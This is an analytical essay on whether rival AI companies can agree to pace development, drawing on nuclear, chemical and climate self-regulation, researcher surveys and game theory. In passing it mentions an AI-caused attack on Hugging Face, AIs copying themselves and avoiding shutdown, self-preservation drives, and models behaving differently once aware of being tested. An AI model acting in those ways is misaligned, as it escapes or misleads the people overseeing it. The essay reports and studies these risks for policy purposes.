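Both companies have also slowed down without waiting for a rival to do the same. OpenAI paused training of GPT-6 Astra for just over two weeks, and Anthropic's delay in pretraining its next model will last at least six weeks.

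Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model, though Amodei said that no incident or credible concern about one had prompted the decision. According to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, he wanted time to protect the company's model weights and improve alignment. More than 100 additional employees, including senior technical leaders, are moving to safety and security work. The delay postpones a release only indirectly and leaves existing products on the market, but some press accounts made it sound more drastic. For example, Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, described it as a pause in releases.

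The direct effect of a delay is lost time. Amodei says the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. If Anthropic's lead were three months, a six-week delay would use up almost half of it, and OpenAI's two-week delay would use up about a sixth of a lead that size. The real loss is probably smaller, since other research continues during a delay.

Investors don't seem to have minded. Anthropic's shares were up 8 percent when news of its delay came out, according to the Financial Times, as cited in HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic*. If the company was still worth about $1.5 trillion, as it was at its listing, that is a gain of roughly $100 billion. Share prices move for many reasons, so one day's rise can't show that investors like caution, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that a company's share price immediately falls whenever it slows down. OpenAI was reportedly seeking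 at least $30 billion from investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion weeks after its own pause, according to Basu.

Sacks therefore had a point when he told the leading companies to slow down without waiting for anyone, since they can do so for weeks. It is less clear that either could slow down for six months, because a rival that is three months behind would by then be ahead. A short delay is also weak evidence of a company's overall direction. When the policy advocate Nathan Calvin criticised Anthropic, Amodei answered with a list of costly choices, including holding back the Mythos model and refusing to sell to Chinese-owned companies. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* discusses Calvin's list, which includes $500 billion in deals for computing power and heavy spending on automating research. The two lists can both be accurate, because Anthropic is delaying one training run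 while spending to make later ones faster.

### Nuclear power: inspectors with an insurer behind them

Companies in some other dangerous industries have policed one another for decades. The most successful example is probably the US nuclear industry. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979, reactor operators feared that one more accident anywhere could put them all out of business. They founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) by the end of the year, and every commercial operator joined.

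The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) sends a team that includes engineers from other operators to each plant about every two years to grade it from 1 to 5. INPO keeps the grades from the public but shares them at a meeting of the industry's chief executives, so the head of a badly run plant has to face colleagues who know about it. *Hostages of Each Other*, a 1994 study by the political scientist Joseph Rees, describes the system.

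Operators also have financial reasons to cooperate. They get much of their property insurance from an insurer they jointly own, which requires INPO membership and considers INPO's grades when setting premiums. Federal rules require reactor owners to carry such insurance, so an operator expelled from INPO might be unable to keep running. Operators also share the cost of a major accident. If the damage exceeds the liability insurance of the plant responsible, each operator can owe more than $150 million for every reactor it owns.

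Even so, peer pressure alone was sometimes too weak. INPO complained for years about the management of Peach Bottom, another Pennsylvania plant, but little changed. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO then sent the owner's board a scathing assessment of its management, and the company's two top executives left. Rees concluded that INPO's influence depended heavily on having a regulator in the background.

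American reactors ran at less than 60 percent of their capacity in 1980 and at about 90 percent in the early 2000s, and emergency shutdowns became much rarer. INPO probably deserves some of the credit, but the regulator also tightened its rules and better operators bought many plants. INPO has also missed serious problems. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a hole the size of a football into the lid of the reactor vessel.

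### Chemicals: a pledge without penalties

In December 1984, gas from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. American chemical companies responded with Responsible Care, a set of codes on pollution, accidents and worker safety that every member of their trade association had to accept. In the programme's first decade, members reported on their own progress with no mandatory outside inspections, and the association did not expel companies for falling short.

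Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the programme's results in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They used the reports on toxic emissions that American factories must file with the government, covering about 3,600 factories and 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by how poisonous it is, then compared each factory's emissions with the level expected for its size and type of production. Companies with dirtier factories were more likely to join the programme. After it began, members reduced their emissions more slowly than non-members.

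The likely explanation is that a company could benefit from the programme's reputation without doing the work. Later findings were more mixed. In a pair of studies published in 2013, Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger tried to correct for existing differences between members and non-members. They found that membership raised toxic air pollution by about 16 percent but reduced accidents by more than two thirds. An explosion wrecks the owner's factory and makes the news, whereas routine pollution mostly harms the neighbours. If AI companies respond the same way, voluntary promises might do much more to prevent embarrassing failures of their own products than to reduce dangers that fall mainly on outsiders.

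### Climate alliances: promises that became a legal risk

In 2021, banks and insurers formed UN-sponsored alliances to align their business with net-zero carbon emissions by 2050. The banks' alliance grew from 43 members to more than 140.

Republican state officials argued that the alliances might violate antitrust law by jointly cutting off loans and insurance to fossil fuel companies. Munich Re left the insurers' alliance in March 2023, citing the antitrust risk. In May, 23 state attorneys general wrote to its members demanding information, and within weeks Allianz, AXA and Swiss Re had also left. The alliance stopped requiring its members to set targets but still closed in 2024. The six largest American banks left the banks' alliance between early December 2024 and early January 2025, just before Trump returned to office. Its remaining members weakened the rules in April 2025 and ended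 it as a membership organisation that October.

No court had ruled that either alliance was illegal, but the legal threat was enough to make members leave. Staying brought lawsuits and political trouble, while leaving had almost no downside.

Banks' climate commitments may have done little for the environment. Parinitha Sastry, Emil Verner and David Marques-Ibanez studied bank lending in Europe and found that banks with climate commitments did not cut their lending to polluting sectors more than other banks did. The banks that already did the most business with polluting industries were especially likely to make commitments, just as heavier polluters were more likely to join Responsible Care.

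### Why INPO lasted, and why AI is a harder case

The accord of September 2026 looks more like Responsible Care or the climate alliances than like INPO:

| | Nuclear power (INPO) | Chemicals in the 1990s | Climate alliances | AI accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks | INPO and engineers from other operators | The company itself | Mostly the company itself | Evaluators that the company chooses |
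| Cost of expulsion or leaving | Possibly the loss of insurance, and so of the business | Small | Almost none | Some embarrassment |
| Insurance | Depends on membership and grades | Not linked | Not linked | Not linked |
| Government | A regulator can close the plant | Regulators limited pollution but didn't enforce the codes | State officials attacked the alliances | No regulator enforces it |
| Shared reputation | One accident threatens everyone | Strong after Bhopal | Weak | Partial |

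A shared reputation was not enough to make every chemical company work on safety. After Bhopal, the companies knew that the public judged them together, yet many still left the safety work to others. The nuclear industry also had an inspector who could tell good members from bad ones, an insurer who set their premiums accordingly, and a regulator who could act when a member ignored both.

AI companies could copy parts of this. Developers could buy liability cover from a shared insurer that required outside evaluation, or Congress could make them share the cost of one another's disasters. There are also far fewer frontier developers than chemical companies, so it would be harder for any one of them to go unnoticed.

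Copying the whole system would be difficult, mainly because AI companies compete. In 1979 most American electricity companies were local monopolies, so an engineer from Ohio could show a plant in Pennsylvania how to run more safely without losing customers to it. AI developers would be helping rivals that want their customers and staff, which is why they argue so much about what evaluators may see. Their reputations are also less closely tied than those of the electricity companies were. After an accident at OpenAI, a worried customer can switch to Claude, so Anthropic may gain unless the accident is bad enough to turn the public or Congress against the whole industry.

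Nuclear safety also largely paid for itself. A reactor that rarely shuts down in an emergency sells more electricity, so INPO's inspectors usually asked for changes the owners wanted anyway. Making an AI agent more reliable may also pay for itself, but pacing does not, because it requires a company to delay a better product. INPO never asked its members to agree to produce less power, and such an agreement would have invited the kind of antitrust attacks that helped destroy the climate alliances.

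INPO's inspectors also worked with a settled technology. Reactors change little from decade to decade, so experience at one plant is a good guide to others. AI evaluators still disagree about how to measure capability, and a model may be out of date before they publish their findings. INPO also took years to gain its authority. The regulator closed Peach Bottom more than seven years after the industry set up its own inspectors, whereas Amodei wrote in September that a dangerous swarm of agents might be only 6 to 12 months away.

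## Whether companies that disagree about the danger can make a deal

The reactor operators who founded INPO all feared that one more accident could put them out of business. The AI industry's leaders do not all share such a fear. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes Amodei as seeing a 10 to 25 percent chance that something would go "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization". Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips that train AI, said in September that there was a "0% chance" of the world ending in 2030, according to TimesLIVE's *Tech leaders and governments split over 'AI doom' fears* (2026).

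The two statements could both be true. Huang was talking about a single year and the end of the world, while Amodei gave no date and described something broader. People who seem to disagree about "the danger" may disagree about how likely a catastrophe is, when it might come, what would reduce the risk, or who should be in charge.

### What the disagreement is about

Even people who have worked at the same company differ in their estimates of the risk of human extinction from AI. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, reports that Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the risk at about 50 percent, without a time limit. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70 percent within three years, assuming nobody regulates AI or coordinates a slowdown.

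Companies may also disagree about when the danger will arrive. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki thinks AI could produce a rapid series of fundamental advances in training "as soon as 2027". The technologist Ramez Naam argued in September that explosive self-improvement was not imminent, because AI could automate only short pieces of research and each further gain would take more resources. A company that expects trouble in 2045 might accept Amodei's odds and still see no reason to delay a model this winter.

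Executives who fear the same danger can also disagree about how to reduce it. Amodei wrote in November that "with the right choices" people can make the risks very small. Mowshowitz replied that even Anthropic's best practices are woefully inadequate. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, also worries about controlling superintelligence, but he thinks Anthropic makes control harder by training Claude on ideas about consciousness and welfare.

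Company leaders also disagree about who should lead oversight. Huamani (2026), in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*, quotes Musk as doubting that officials understand AI well enough to approve models, so he prefers a week or two of review by competitors. Hassabis would model his standards body on the one that supervises American stockbrokers, probably with industry funding. Nadella wants academics and many countries represented. All three favour some outside check, but a negotiation among them could fail over who does the checking, even if nobody disputed the size of the danger.

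### What surveys of researchers found

The newest large survey suggests that catastrophe is a minority worry among AI researchers. In the summer of 2024, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues emailed 99,516 researchers who had published AI papers, and they analysed 4,260 responses in *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026). When asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?", only 3 percent named existential risk and another 4 percent named alignment and control. The most common answer was malicious use, at 11 percent. Overall, 87 percent thought AI's benefits outweighed or matched its risks.

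A 2023 survey by the research group AI Impacts seems to point the other way. In it, 1,321 people estimated how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. Their median estimate was 5 percent and their mean was 16.2 percent, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The mean is much higher because some respondents gave very high numbers.

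Both results could be true of the same researcher, who might see a 5 percent chance of extinction but still worry most about fake news, which is already here. The wording of the questions also matters. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American AI association, declined to take part in the 2023 survey because he thought many of its questions took a doomer's perspective (quoted in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*). O'Donovan and colleagues add that asking for a probability hides how unsure researchers are. But their data include only about 4 percent of the people they emailed, most of whom worked in universities or research organisations, and they collected it two years before the attack on Hugging Face.

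Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, looked for the beliefs behind the numbers. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors of papers at a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 replied. Their answers formed two clusters. People who see AI as a controllable tool tend to think that future systems won't have goals of their own and that talk of catastrophe is overstated. People who see it as an uncontrollable agent expect advanced systems to try to preserve themselves. The table gives average agreement on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree):

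| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Technical researchers should consider catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

The groups differ only slightly on whether AIs will try to preserve themselves, but they differ a lot on whether people could still switch them off. The last row is the most encouraging for a deal, because people who think the risks are overstated may still want researchers to consider them.

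Less concerned respondents also knew less about safety research. Of all respondents, 63 percent either hadn't heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. It is the idea that AIs with very different goals will seek the same means, such as staying switched on. (This conflicts with the abstract, which says that only 21 percent had heard of it.) Field concludes that explaining the basic concepts might help. But people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about its dangers, and the sample included only about ten safety researchers, most of them from one fellowship in Cambridge.

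The Forecasting Research Institute tested more directly whether explanation resolves this disagreement. Its *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes eight weeks in spring 2023 in which 11 experts who were worried about AI and 11 skeptics studied the risk together. Nine of the skeptics were superforecasters, people with outstanding records at predicting world events. The worried group's median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25 to 20 percent, while the skeptics' rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent.

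Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain their disagreement. They also agreed that powerful AI was likely, and both put the chance of it by 2100 at about 90 percent. But the worried group's median date for AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the skeptics' was 2450. Their estimates of the chance of a severe bad outcome within the next thousand years were fairly close, at 40 percent for the worried group and 30 percent for the skeptics.

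They also started from different views of the world. The skeptics thought the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group had in mind the extinction of many large mammals after humans arrived. The participants looked for questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and should change people's minds, but one of the best they found would close only about 5 percent of the gap between the groups on average. The study was small, and its funder's staff helped choose the worried group. Still, executives with billions of dollars at stake seem unlikely to listen more patiently.

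### The case for thinking the danger manageable

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have made the most developed skeptical argument in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so calling AI normal doesn't mean they think it is unimportant.

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) restate their argument that a long chain of events separates a more capable model from any effect on society. Benefits and harms arise when people deploy AI, not when a company develops it, and employers, regulators and professions can intervene at many points in between. Many limits on AI's power also lie outside the system, so an AI can't remove them by improving its own design. If they are right, how fast capabilities grow matters less than how well everyone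 else prepares.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan concede a good deal to the other side in their latest statement, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026). They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and take recursive self-improvement seriously enough to test for it. In their first tests, AI agents attempted open-ended research, and expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. The three writers accept that slowing down "can buy valuable time", but they want society's resilience, which they consider the most neglected defence, to become central.

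A company that holds this view isn't reckless to refuse to slow its training. It may think that a year of fixing vulnerable software would prevent more harm than a year of slower training, and that the fixes would also protect people against developers who never signed the agreement.

The Hugging Face attack is awkward for this argument, because the model responsible was still an internal prototype. A defender could answer that better isolation, a limit outside the model, would have stopped it. The deeper objection comes from the forecasters behind the *AI 2027* scenario. They expect self-improvement within 2 to 10 years to produce systems that can overcome such barriers, and AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* calls this disagreement "paradigmatic". The rejected papers don't settle it either. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that AI research resembles mathematics,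 where AI went from failing at arithmetic in 2023 to solving a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours, as quoted in Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*

### How a difference of opinion can make a deal possible

Suppose a company gains 2 by racing and would lose 100 in a catastrophe. Company A thinks any company that races adds 10 percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe. A would therefore expect to lose 10 by racing and gain only 2, so it holds back. Company B thinks racing adds only 0.5 percentage points, an expected loss of 0.5, so it races and expects to come out 1.5 ahead.

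A and B could make a deal without agreeing about the danger. B's restraint is worth 10 to A, because A would suffer in a catastrophe that B caused, and it costs B only 1.5. If A paid B 4 to hold back, A would be 6 better off by its own estimate and B would be 2.5 better off by its own.

| A's estimate of the added risk | B's estimate | Most A would pay for B's restraint | Least B would accept | Result |
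|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 10 points | 10 | Nothing | Both hold back without a payment |
| 10 points | 0.5 points | 10 | 1.5 | A payment can satisfy both |
| 0.5 points | 0.5 points | 0.5 | 1.5 | Both race |

Paying a competitor to hold back is the clearest kind of antitrust violation. A government could make the payment instead. Company A could also give away safety tools that make caution easier for company B, which carries much less legal risk.

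Even a legal payment would reward bluffing. If B privately thought that racing added 3 points, it would hold back without being paid, but by claiming to see almost no danger it might collect as much as 10. New companies might also start racing in order to be paid to stop. And if several companies shared A's fears, each would hope that another would pay.

People who disagree about a risk can often use insurance instead. B could promise to pay A 100 if a catastrophe happened. B would expect this promise to cost it 0.5, and A would pay up to 10 for it. But as with liability, B might be unable to pay.

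### The most optimistic company sets the pace

Without a deal, the outcome depends on the company that worries least. In 2016, the philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called a general version of this problem the unilateralist's curse. It arises when any member of a group can act alone and everyone bears the consequences. Even if all the members mean well and judge equally carefully, someone is likely to be too optimistic by chance.

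In the example above, racing is worthwhile if it adds less than 2 percentage points of risk. Suppose it actually adds 4, so nobody should race. Suppose also that each company's estimate contains a random error with a standard deviation of 2 points. A single company then has a 16 percent chance of underestimating the risk enough to race. With five companies making independent errors, the chance that at least one will do so is 58 percent. If companies could race only when at least three of the five thought it worthwhile, the chance of anyone racing would fall to 3 percent.

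Bostrom and his co-authors suggested that when any member of a group can act alone, each should defer to what the group as a whole would decide, for example by voting. AI companies would risk violating antitrust law if they voted on one another's training runs. But even without an agreement, a company that is alone in thinking a step is safe can treat its rivals' restraint as evidence that it has missed something.

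Real companies' errors are not independent, because the companies read the same papers and hire one another's researchers. They may all underestimate the same danger, and a vote wouldn't correct that. People who think AI is too dangerous to build also tend not to start AI companies, so the vote would leave out many of the pessimists. Requiring unanimity would create the opposite problem, since the most pessimistic company could block a safe step.

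### When every company expects to win

A race can also continue because companies are optimistic about themselves. In 1995, the political scientist James Fearon asked why countries fight wars when both sides would save lives and money by agreeing beforehand on the likely outcome. One explanation, which others had already proposed, is that each side expects to win.

Suppose two AI companies compete for a market worth 10, and each would lose 2 to accidents and wasted effort if they race. If both think they have an even chance of winning, each expects 5 − 2 = 3 from the race, so both would prefer to split the market equally, getting 5 each. But if each thinks it has a 75 percent chance, each expects 7.5 − 2 = 5.5. Together they would need at least 11 to give up the race, so no split of a market worth 10 would satisfy both.

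Fearon pointed out that conflicting estimates of strength don't fully explain why two sides fail to make a deal, because they could compare what they know and correct their estimates. They often don't, because each side has private information about its own strength and a reason to exaggerate that strength. Similarly, each AI company knows its own unreleased models but has to guess at its rivals'. A company that seems stronger can demand better terms, but proving its strength may require revealing the methods behind it.

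A limit on the pace of development tends to preserve the current ranking, so it is least attractive to a company that is in third place and expects to be first within a year. An outside evaluator could reduce that company's optimism by telling it that its rivals are further ahead than it thought, but learning that the race is close could make the company more optimistic.

### Beliefs that follow interests

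Companies' views of the danger may also reflect their interests. Huang says existing laws are enough, and a slowdown might reduce demand for his chips. On the other side, Thompson (2026) argues in *Frontier Overhangs* that the calls for pacing may be sincere, but that pacing would also give the leading companies time to deal with problems caused by their models' rapid progress.

People tend to accept welcome evidence quickly and look for faults in unwelcome evidence, so two honest executives with opposite interests can read the same incident report and each become more confident in their own view of the danger. Critics of AI safety make a similar point about safety researchers, whose work matters most if the danger is real.

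Interests can also change what people do without changing what they believe. In 2015, Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", and he co-founded OpenAI that year. Musk backed a six-month halt in 2023 and founded xAI a few months later.

Changing a company's incentives may therefore work better than arguing with it about the danger. Insurance premiums like those in the nuclear industry would give a company a reason to look for problems early, whether or not its chief executive believed AI could cause human extinction.

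### Why exchanging opinions doesn't settle the matter

A theorem by the mathematician Robert Aumann seems to rule out lasting disagreement between rational people. *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976) considers two people with a common prior, meaning that they would assign the same probabilities if they had the same evidence. Each receives private evidence and updates correctly on it. Aumann proved that if their resulting estimates of an event's probability are common knowledge, the estimates must be equal. Common knowledge means that both people know the estimates, both know that they both know them, and so on without end.

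Suppose companies A and B both start with a 10 percent estimate that a new kind of model is dangerous. Each privately runs a test that sounds an alarm 80 percent of the time if the danger is real and 20 percent of the time if it isn't. A's test sounds an alarm, which raises its estimate to 31 percent. B's doesn't, which lowers its estimate to 3 percent. If they announce these numbers, each can work out what the other's test showed. The two results cancel out, and both companies return to 10 percent without exchanging any data.

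AI companies don't meet the theorem's conditions. The forecasters who compared AI to the arrival of humans and those who expected slow change had different priors, so they would still have disagreed after seeing the same evidence. Companies' estimates aren't common knowledge either, because executives rarely give numbers and may be talking about different events when they do. Each company also has to believe the other's number is honest. If A thinks B would announce 3 percent whatever its test showed, A learns nothing from the announcement and stays at 31 percent.

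### What the summer of 2026 changed

Many people expect the disagreement to fade as evidence accumulates. The summer of 2026 is a rough test of that expectation, because all the leaders saw the Hugging Face attack and the signs that AI research was accelerating.

| Leader | Earlier position | Position in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei | Saw a serious risk, but thought the 2023 call for a pause made little sense | Called for pacing |
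| Altman | Called superhuman AI probably the greatest threat to humanity (2015) | Backed pacing |
| Musk | Supported a six-month halt (2023) | Backed Amodei's essay |
| Zuckerberg | More optimistic than some of his peers | Said each lab could ensure safety by itself |

Everyone in the table who endorsed pacing was already worried, and Zuckerberg remained opposed to coordination. Amodei changed his position the most. He explained that he had changed his mind about the remedy, because he now thought researchers could make good use of extra time. He did not say that he had raised his estimate of the overall chance of a catastrophe.

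The evidence persuaded some other people. ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* discusses how the attack reached members of the public whom years of talk about extinction had not. This fits the Forecasting Research Institute's study, in which skeptics generally distrusted theoretical arguments but said that real demonstrations of dangerous behaviour would shift their views. Even Zuckerberg and Huang signed the White House accord, which calls for outside auditors.

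Much of the evidence isn't really shared, though. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's progress had clearly accelerated only if one counted its unreleased models. That made it easier for someone outside the company to argue, as Naam did in September, that progress showed no sign of accelerating. Many people who read METR's findings in November moved towards expecting self-improvement sooner, but Mowshowitz changed his expectations only slightly because he had already expected something similar.

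Seeing the private data doesn't guarantee agreement either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations remained very uncertain about how to combine it.

The summer is an imperfect test, because executives' public statements may not reveal what they believe, and their commercial interests changed over the same period. But if a few months of dramatic evidence didn't lead the companies to agree about the danger, those that want a deal soon probably need one that works while they still disagree.

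### Agreeing on triggers

Companies can agree on what they will do if something happens without agreeing on how likely it is. A family can decide to leave home if the river reaches a certain mark, even if one member expects a flood and another thinks the idea is absurd.

Return to the companies that hold back if they think racing has more than a 2 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. A puts it at 10 percent and B at 0.5 percent. They find a test that they both trust, which sounds an alarm 90 percent of the time if racing would cause a catastrophe and 20 percent of the time if it wouldn't. After the test, their estimates would be:

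| | A's estimate | B's estimate | What they do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the test | 10% | 0.5% | A holds back and B races |
| Alarm | 33% | 2.2% | Both hold back |
| No alarm | 1.4% | 0.06% | Both race |

The companies still disagree enormously about the danger after an alarm, but they act alike. This requires them to agree on how reliable the test is, which may be easier than agreeing on the danger. Company B would also accept the arrangement more readily than an immediate slowdown, because it thinks there is only about a 20 percent chance that it will have to stop.

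Such a test is hard to find. In the Forecasting Research Institute's study, the questions most informative to the worried group mostly differed from those most informative to the skeptics. But one of the strongest questions was relevant to both groups, which was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown.

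The opposing camps have already agreed on some precautions. In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint essay from November 2025, they all supported independent audits during training, protection for whistleblowers, and government monitoring for secret bursts of self-improvement. The worried authors expected such a burst within about a decade. Narayanan and Kapoor expected bottlenecks in the outside world to prevent one, but they agreed that rapid secret progress would be dangerous if they were wrong. (The authors also agreed that AI would not be able to discover new science independently by early 2029, which its mathematical breakthroughs in 2026 have already made look too cautious.)

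Companies could use OpenAI's proposed thresholds as their own triggers. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposes that developers stop at a common limit until they reach a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. One such milestone, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, is a successor to today's monitors that read a model's written reasoning. Each lab could make this promise individually, as Kaplan notes, so the proposal doesn't depend on a formal contract between competitors.

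OpenAI's models began producing groundbreaking mathematics at a log-perplexity of about 0.76, and Pachocki expects more new abilities to appear between 0.70 and 0.68. If the first limit were 0.70, a company starting from 0.76 would reach it in about five months at the pace since early 2026, or in almost three years at the earlier pace. A company that expected progress to return to its earlier pace might therefore accept the limit because it seemed years away, while a more worried company would value the protection it offered by next spring.

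This kind of agreement is risky because the company that signed casually will be the most surprised when the limit starts to restrict it. It may then dispute the measurement, since perplexity depends on the text used to calculate it. Mint's *Explained* adds another difficulty, which Pachocki acknowledged. Nobody knows how low perplexity can go, and near that minimum a small improvement could mean a large jump in ability.

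Anthropic's case shows that even one company can find it hard to tell whether a trigger has been met. On November 9, Anthropic reported that its new Mythos 5.2 model had not met the safety policy's threshold for a doubled pace of progress, though this was uncertain. The next day, it told investors that it had met the threshold, based on its overall progress and what it expected from future models. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other about the company's direction. Rivals that share a trigger would have to specify which of these counts, and preferably let an outsider decide whether the trigger has been met.

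A trigger also works only if the danger becomes visible in time. Pachocki expects today's methods of checking alignment to get worse as models become more aware of being tested. Suppose the test in the example caught a dangerous model only 30 percent of the time instead of 90, with the same rate of false alarms. After an alarm, B would still put the risk below 1 percent and race. Without an alarm, A would still put it at about 9 percent and hold back. Either way, the companies would be no closer to acting alike than before the test.
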